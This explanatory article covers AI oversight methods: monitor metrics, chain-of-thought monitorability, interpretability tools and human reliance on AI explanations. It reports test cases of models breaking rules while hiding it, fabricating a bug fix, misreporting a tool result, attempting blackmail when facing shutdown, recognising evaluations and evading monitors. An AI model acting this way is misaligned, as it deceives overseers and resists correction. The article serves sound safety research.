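The monitor that flags nothing is correct 75% of the time but rightly gets a g-mean² of zero. However, g-mean² is the product of TPR and TNR, so it doesn't show which kind of error a monitor makes, and developers should publish both rates. A monitor with a TPR of 0.72 and a perfect TNR would get the same 0.72 as the monitor in the table. In a shop where one conversation in a thousand goes wrong, all of the first monitor's flags would be right, compared with fewer than 1% of the flags from the monitor in the table.

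Intervention tests need a correction because some agents would have given the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues run each problem many times with and without the intervention. If p₁ is the share of runs that give the hinted answer with the hint and p₀ the share without it, then:

R_effect = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Say 60 of 100 runs give the hinted answer with the hint, and 20 of 100 without it. At most 20 of the 60 would have happened anyway, so the hint caused at least 40, and R_effect is two-thirds. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this figure to correct the share of those runs that the monitor flags:

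score = min(share flagged / R_effect, 1)

A monitor that flags 30 of the 60 runs has a raw score of 0.5 and a corrected score of 0.5 / 0.667, or 0.75. The correction is rough because any 40 flags give a corrected score of 1, even if 20 of them fall on runs where the hint made no difference.

Chance can also distort the result. If a hint has no effect, about half of the measured effects will still be positive. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of each problem's 30 runs per condition to decide whether the hint had a real effect, and score the monitor only on the other 12. This changed one of their findings. Late in training, one model rarely underperformed on purpose, so the monitor had little to detect and most of what remained was noise. An earlier test of deliberate underperformance had made the model appear less monitorable at that stage.

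### What erodes the evidence

Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Earlier OpenAI research, as described by the Russian business publication Инк, found that a relatively small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so an operator who chooses it pays more for every request. A developer who penalises long reasoning in training to save money may also be removing evidence.

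Training can distort the written reasoning more directly. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks safe, the model may learn to write safe-looking reasoning without changing what it does. Korbak and colleagues warn that training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same weights usually produce the reasoning and the reply, so training the reply can change the reasoning too. Human raters who can read the reasoning may let it influence their scores. And if developers use a monitor to find and fix the tasks on which models cheat openly, they may select for models that cheat without writing about it.

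This pressure can arise by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded chains of thought during some training runs, investigated, and concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. That is fairly reassuring about those models, but the incident also shows that a policy of not grading chains of thought needs a technical check to catch accidental grading.

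Reasoning can also move outside the chain of thought. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives three reasons why the company can rely on the chain of thought less and less. Models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning. In the shop, the front-desk agent might do its thinking in its messages to the refund agent. A training grader may well score those messages, so they lack the protection that private reasoning has.

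Architecture affects how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, in which a model processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. This loosens the limit on how much a model can compute before writing, which the argument from necessity depends on. Pachocki says that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so the argument has force for now. It would be weaker for a model that could loop hundreds of times.

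### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra at most lengths of text, as did one that read both the reasoning and the actions. A monitor that read only the actions did better on Astra.

Much of the loss came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrows when OpenAI compares texts of equal length, but an overseer can rarely make that comparison. Customers choose a level of reasoning effort, and at medium effort Astra writes much less than Sol and scores lower in almost every test. In a few tests, Astra's text was also less informative than Sol's at the same length. One set of health questions showed the same failure as the hint experiments. A planted opinion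 from the patient shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion.

OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. High controllability makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Six months later, the company's tests on texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens showed a steep rise: GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. However, controllability is an imperfect proxy for monitorability. Across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the relationship between the two depended on the instruction and the test.

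People disagree about the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the text, and says that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for greater capability alone to explain. OpenAI's November follow-up, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), gives the critics some support. It found that better base models and some architectural changes improved reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase controllability. Several of these factors are developers' choices. But the study relied on proxies for monitorability, and its researchers still expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale.

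OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better aligned than Sol. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the evidence for better alignment comes from reading Astra's written reasoning, which has become less informative. This objection weakens the comparison of flags only a little. Astra's true rate would match Sol's only if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's serious actions as of Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data, because they are visible without the reasoning. The objection is much stronger for claims about what Astra was thinking. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, but Astra may have been aware of a test without writing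 about it.

The decline continued after GPT-6 Astra. Recent models sometimes succeed when testers instruct them to evade monitoring, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

Reading the reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, Exame reports. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A plausible explanation for an action could also have persuaded the monitor to excuse it. An overseer can limit this risk by running one monitor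 on the actions alone and another on everything, then reviewing whatever either one flags. This produces more false alarms, but in this simulation the pair would have missed at most 19% of the violations.

### What overseers need, and why developers hide the text

A single sentence in an agent's reasoning can reveal why it acted. The log therefore has to include the raw reasoning, since a summary may omit that sentence.

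Outside assessors need the raw reasoning text too. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting expressed awareness of being evaluated. Apollo could compare this rate with GPT-5.5's but not with that of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had never had access to that model's reasoning. Assessors also need to choose their own tools. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK institute to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's models, and the institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

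Graders used in training should not see the model's written reasoning. OpenAI gave METR raw reasoning for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR lists the company's restraint in showing reasoning to graders among the practices that reassured it. The software should remove the reasoning before sending a run to the grader and log what the grader received, so that an auditor can check that the reasoning was withheld.

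There may be exceptions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels. This stage improved monitorability in three models after other training had degraded their reasoning. The result is promising, but reasoning can predict an output well without reporting what caused it. Korbak and colleagues also accept that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in alignment.

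Developers need to measure monitorability for every release, because it can change a lot from one model to the next. OpenAI has promised to report it in system cards as long as monitoring models' reasoning remains important to its safety strategy. The reports should cover the effort settings that customers use, and should include results for monitors that can read the reasoning and monitors that can't. OpenAI also says it will not accept further degradation in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit in Astra's system card, so outsiders can't tell how close its models are to reaching it.

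Developers have reasons to hide the raw reasoning text from users or show only a summary. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model mainly to protect it from supervision during training. If customers could read every odd or offensive thought, the company would come under pressure to train the model to write nicer ones. Korbak and colleagues share this worry but make no recommendation on whether to show users the text. Pachocki's secondary reason is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the text.

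Both are sensible reasons to keep the text from the general public, but they don't justify withholding it from an assessor who is bound by a confidentiality agreement and has no say in how the model is trained. A customer like the shop is a harder case, since it is responsible for its agents' refunds but may never receive their raw reasoning. The provider could store the reasoning for an agreed period, run a monitor over it, pass any flags to the shop, and release the relevant text when the shop has to investigate a payment. Until then, the shop should mark any summary in its log as a summary, because the summariser may have left out a reason the agent gave.

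## Interpretability: reading the model's internal computation

Even a model that writes down little of its reasoning, such as GPT-6 Astra, produces activations. For every token, each layer produces a vector of thousands of numbers, some of which may encode the fact that a customer's order is 45 days old. The numbers have no labels, so researchers use interpretability methods to propose them. Much of the difficulty is in checking whether a proposed label is right.

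### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its refund agent registers that an order is too old to qualify. A researcher takes activations from a few hundred conversations, uses the order dates to mark each one "late" or "in time", and fits this formula:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the order is late. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is near 1 for the late orders and near 0 for the others.

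Two-dimensional activations are enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (2, −1) and b = −1:

| Order | Activation h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | (2, 1) | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 88% |
| In time | (0, 2) | 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 | 5% |

Probes take so little compute that an operator could apply one to every token an agent processes. But each probe covers only one concept, which someone has to think of and label examples for. A probe can also pick up the wrong signal. If most of the late orders in the labelled set came from angry customers, the probe may detect anger and miss a polite customer with a late order. Testing the probe on conversations unlike those used to fit it would expose this error.

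Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. The agent may encode the order's age but not use it when deciding on the refund.

### Testing a label by changing the activation

A researcher can test whether the agent uses the information by changing the activation during a run. Subtracting w from the late order's activation changes it from (2, 1) to (0, 2), the in-time order's activation, and p drops from 88% to 5%. If the agent bases its decision on the order's age, the decision should change.

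Suppose the rest of the network turns h = (h₁, h₂) into a refund score, and the agent pays the refund whenever the score is above 2. Agent A, which applies the policy, computes the score as 2h₂ − h₁. Agent B, which pays regardless of the date, computes it as 2h₂ + h₁.

| | Late order, unedited (2, 1) | Late order, edited (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0, refuses | 4, pays |
| Agent B | 4, pays | 4, pays |

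The probe is equally accurate for both agents, but the edit changes only Agent A's decision. Nobody can write down such a formula for a real model, so the researcher makes the edit, lets the model finish, and compares the outcomes. The researcher should also try a random edit of the same size, because any large enough edit can change what a model does.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. They first built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that it tends to make the model say, now or later. They calculated how a small change to an activation in one layer affects the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

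J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

This gives one matrix, J, per layer. Multiplying an activation by J approximates what the remaining layers would typically do with it. The model's output step then converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, a swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for this test, because random damage to the activations would rarely produce one specific wrong answer.

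The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts the J-lens picks up have a similar role in a language model. The model uses them when it reports or reasons about something, but much of its routine processing does not use them.

One of their experiments also shows how a plausible label can fail a causal test. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout regardless of the task. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. The label was correct in both tasks,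 so anyone who only inspected the readout would have accepted it, but the part of the activation it described had almost no influence on the language the model wrote in.

### Sparse autoencoders

The J-lens is limited to concepts with a one-token name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of concepts, called features. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild activations using only a few features at a time:

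f = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first line calculates how active each feature is, using ReLU to replace negative values with zero. The second rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its feature's activity. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second, the sparsity penalty, penalises feature activity. The constant λ sets the balance between them. A person or a language model then labels each feature, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

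The penalty makes features easier to read, but it also affects which features the SAE uses to explain an activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0) for "damaged", (0, 1) for "late" and (0.6, 0.8) for "disputed refund". The activation equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), and it also equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are exact, but the first has a penalty of 7λ and the second 5λ, so training favours the single feature. The SAE can therefore merge damage and lateness into one feature even if the model handles them separately.

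The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If the true activity is 5, the loss for an estimate f is (5 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 5 − λ/2. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, changes the design to reduce such side effects.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, of which they recovered only 9%. Real activations may be easier or harder, but this is a poor result on the task SAEs are designed for.

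Results on practical tasks have also been disappointing. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAEs to try to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data (*Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*). The SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

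*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) came to a similar conclusion. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler methods could also do other tasks for which SAEs had seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. The paper points out that earlier successes, such as removing a bias from a classifier, had each examined a single example in detail.

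These comparisons somewhat favour probes, because a probe gets labelled examples of exactly what it has to find. The main attraction of an SAE is that it might reveal something nobody thought to label. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the same team as the second study, allows that a future form of SAE may prove useful, but argues for judging the method by real tasks instead of by how well it rebuilds activations. Anthropic has kept using SAEs, alongside newer methods.

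### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the output. An attribution graph estimates this for one prompt and one output. It starts from the contribution of each feature:

contribution of feature i ≈ f_i × ∂(output score) / ∂f_i

The second factor is a gradient, the rate at which the output score changes when the feature's activity changes slightly. Repeating the calculation between earlier and later features produces a diagram of arrows from the input to the output.

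*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder while assessing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Testers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result, despite instructions to report results accurately.

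A reviewer with only the transcript might suspect that the model had lied or that it had overlooked the tool's output. The attribution graph showed features for both numbers. The model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and this contributed more to the final reply than the tool's 92. A separate method, which describes activations in words, produced references to deception only at the misreported answer, not in the text before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

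The graph explains only one reply, and the model may produce other replies differently. Any mistakes in the underlying features also carry over to the graph. Gradients measure the effects of small changes, so they can mislead when either of two features is enough to cause an action. For example, if "damaged" or "angry customer" alone is enough to make an agent pay, slightly changing one may have no effect, so both can appear unimportant. The way to check is to remove the features, both separately and together.

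### Models that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The researcher inserts activation vectors at reserved places in the oracle's prompt and adds a question, such as whether the model has noticed that an order is late. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that oracles can handle situations outside their training data and that they match or beat earlier methods on auditing benchmarks.

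The drawback of this convenience is that the oracle can guess an answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simply rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's own confidence is little help in catching such errors. Fine-tuning can also leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts, so an answer of "no" may reflect the oracle's training rather than the activation.

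A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, needs no question. It consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The first turns an activation h into a written description z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The second model, R, rebuilds the activation from the description, on the idea that a description good enough for this must contain much of what the activation holds. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

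This loss does not reward true or readable descriptions, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that they relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

False claims are a bigger problem. They appeared in the descriptions at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce it. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included a source that wasn't in the text. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, because there is no text to check claims about the model's unspoken reasoning against.

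Causal tests can help here too. In one toy experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit of the activations. This is good evidence because the edit concerned only the reward and the researchers had to predict its effect on the answer. But it is also fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface, and in another experiment, an edit meant to change the rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

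### What these methods found before release

Anthropic introduced audits based on interpretability in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025). Anthropic's later assessments are the most detailed public examples of such work, though they are a developer's account of its own models. Outsiders can try the methods on open models, as Hugging Face did with a small J-lens example, but they can't repeat the experiments on Claude's activations.

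The most convincing case involves early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Korean or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a non-native English speaker well before it switched languages. In one conversation, the first obvious clue was the word "vodka", but the descriptions included references to Russian before that point, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". These findings led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the hypothesis with evidence from outside the model.

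Other findings concern a model's internal activity while it was breaking a rule. During the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the model had to complete a task without macros (small reusable pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the NLA descriptions did, and they described the line as a way to mislead the grader. The company's SAE had features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card. *Section 4a*, from the same collection, adds that features for concealment were regularly active during rule-breaking even when the written reasoning gave no sign of it.

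Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to transcripts from the Opus 4.6 assessment. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" when it began to add the bug. A careful reader of the transcript would have caught the fabrication anyway, but the readout is evidence that the model hadn't simply confused its own edit with a real bug.

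A few striking transcripts can't show how often the same words appear when a model is doing nothing wrong. Programmers often use "fake" data in honest tests, so an overseer who wanted an alarm based on that word would first need to know the alarm's false-positive rate.

This kind of evidence could also show whether the model in the EchoLeak attack failed to recognise the hidden instructions or recognised and obeyed them. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, and the model left them out of its reply without explanation. The J-lens readout contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, so the model had probably recognised them as a trick.

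### When a model recognises a test

Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model has recognised the test. Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they are being tested, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, generated an NLA description for each token, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

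The researchers chose 5% because they had flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations. That baseline is rough, since 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 14%. The counting rule also magnifies small errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the false-positive rate for transcripts would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the percentages. More realistic prompts produced the same number of flags or fewer in all 11 evaluations the researchers rewrote.

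In the blackmail evaluation, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own reasoning did, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

Gurnee and colleagues went further and removed the model's recognition that it was being tested. They used the same scenario, in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. At first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs and wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of them. The researchers then deleted the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark", from the model's activations. After this change, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and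 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

The edited model still refused in the large majority of runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. Deleting 28 directions may also have disturbed something else, and customers don't use the edited model. But an assessor who saw only behaviour would have had 180 runs without blackmail. By the rule of three, the assessor would have put the blackmail rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence, based on a test that the model usually recognised. In this case, the written reasoning would have revealed the recognition. In the seven evaluations where Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested, an assessor without access to activations would have had no sign that it recognised the test.

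Such findings don't necessarily delay a release. All Things How, a technology site, reported that suppressing the same kind of recognition increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic said this needed more work and released the model before fully resolving it.

### Whether interpretability can rule out a danger

It would greatly help overseers if someone could inspect a model's internals and certify that it has no tendency to deceive. No current method comes close, and there is disagreement about whether any ever could.

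One obstacle is incomplete coverage. The concepts that the J-lens picks up never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, though this figure somewhat overstates the gap because much of the rest seems to be grammar and bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these concepts would be sufficient, because a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them. For example, if Agent B pays refunds out of something like habit, "ignore the policy" may never appear in a readout. NLAs may also miss information that a model holds but can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

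Several explanations can fit the same activation, as in the example with (3, 4). Causal tests can eliminate some of them, but only for the cases tested. Even a correct explanation may not answer the important question. *Anthropic announces interpretability advances*, a forum post on earlier SAE research, points out that a system may think about bioweapons in order to make them or to prevent them. The post also argues that nobody will be able to follow all the thinking of a highly capable AI.

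The compute required makes full coverage harder still. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens. Describing a single layer's activation at every token of a million-token transcript would produce about 500 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens per transcript. Probes and the J-lens take far less compute to run but are less expressive. SAEs are expensive to train, which was limiting research outside industry, so Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a large set for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*.

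These are good reasons not to treat interpretability as proof that a model lacks a dangerous tendency, but much weaker reasons to do without it, because an incomplete check can still be useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, behavioural tests miss it 30% of the time, and neither these tests nor internal checks raise false alarms. After clean tests, the probability of the tendency is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.9), or 3.2%. Suppose the model also passes an internal check that misses half of all cases. If the check's misses are independent of the tests' misses, the probability falls to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.9), or 1.6%. If the check catches only models that the tests would have caught, the probability stays at 3.2%.

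The value of the check depends on how independent it is. Interpretability can reasonably be considered independent of what a model says and does under test, but the tools often come from the same source as the model. Activation oracles and NLAs start as copies of the model and could share its blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes Anthropic's assessment on similar grounds, because most of the evaluators were models from the same family and their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An assessor can reduce this risk by confirming important findings with a simpler method, such as a probe, or with evidence from outside the model, as in the case of the faulty training data. We also lack a figure for how often internal checks miss real problems, which researchers can estimate by planting faults in models.

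Training could also destroy the independence, as it can with written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when somebody interrupted its work with a question. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more common in its J-lens readouts even without an interruption. On 27 transcripts about fabricated bugs, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers deleted the directions for those words, the score rose to 0.22, so in this experiment the readout and the behaviour had improved together.

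If a developer rewarded a model whenever a deception probe detected nothing, the model could learn to encode deception in a form that the probe misses. The probe's results would then improve without the model becoming more honest. Developers who want to rely on internal checks should therefore keep at least some of them out of training, and record which ones they used in training.

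## Explanations for the person supervising a decision

A loan officer deciding on one application has the application, the model's recommendation to refuse it, and perhaps a few lines of explanation, but she won't be reading the model's activations. Where the law requires human oversight of such decisions, she may be the person who provides it. She has to accept or override the recommendation, and it isn't obvious that the explanation helps her tell whether the recommendation is right.

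### How SHAP and LIME divide up a score

Suppose the bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing anyone below 55. An average applicant scores 60. This applicant has a high income, a large debt and two missed payments, and scores 42. A feature-attribution method divides the 18-point difference among those three facts, using only the model's inputs and outputs.

SHAP, probably the best-known method, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. In a simple version, the software scores every mixture of this applicant's facts and an average applicant's:

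| Facts taken from this applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Income | 66 |
| Debt | 52 |
| Missed payments | 50 |
| Income and debt | 58 |
| Income and missed payments | 56 |
| Debt and missed payments | 36 |
| All three | 42 |

It then adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. Debt lowers the score by 8 if it comes before the missed payments (for example, from 60 to 52) and by 14 if it comes after them (from 50 to 36). Each happens in three of the six orders, so debt's contribution is −11. The same calculation gives −13 for the missed payments and +6 for income, and the contributions add up to the score:

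60 + 6 − 11 − 13 = 42

Each extra input doubles the number of mixtures. A model with 30 inputs would need over a billion, so practical tools use a sample of them or take shortcuts.

LIME makes many altered copies of the application, scores each with the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. If each copy replaces just one fact with the average applicant's, the formula gives +6 for income, −14 for debt and −16 for the missed payments. These differ from SHAP's numbers because debt and missed payments together lower the score by 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits those 6 points between the two, while LIME here counts all 6 for each.

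The difference matters if the officer gives the applicant advice. From SHAP's −11, she might conclude that reducing the debt to an average level would raise the score to 53, which would still mean a refusal. The score would actually rise to 56.

Both methods describe how the model uses the data, but they don't check whether the data are true. If the missed payments belong to somebody else with the same name, SHAP will still give them −13, which accurately describes their effect on the model's output. The explanation helps only if it prompts the officer to check the payments.

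### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

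Whether the person or the AI was better at the task did matter. In one set of experiments that they cite, an AI that was right 73% of the time advised people on two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This is awkward for oversight, because organisations often bring in AI for tasks where it outperforms their staff.

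An average effect near zero could also mean that explanations lead people to follow both good and bad advice more often, so that the benefits and harms cancel out. Studies therefore need to report separately what people do when the AI is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an incorrect output. One cause is automation bias, a tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contradictory information.

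Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore gave only partial protection. Because the researchers invented the suggestions, these figures can't be used to predict how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

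In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not reduce the harm from systematically biased AI predictions. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% with ordinary AI predictions and explanations, but fell by 11.3% when the predictions were biased. The explanations revealed the fault by highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

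Language models can produce fluent arguments for a recommendation, which might make errors easier or harder to spot. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. Some worked alone, and others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, as a plain answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who received the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those given the plain answer.

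Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 cases when it reasoned and 15 when it didn't. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured reasoning, but reasoning had no significant benefit in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. The ranked list was clearly worse for catching errors, as radiologists adopted its first diagnosis in 63–80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong.

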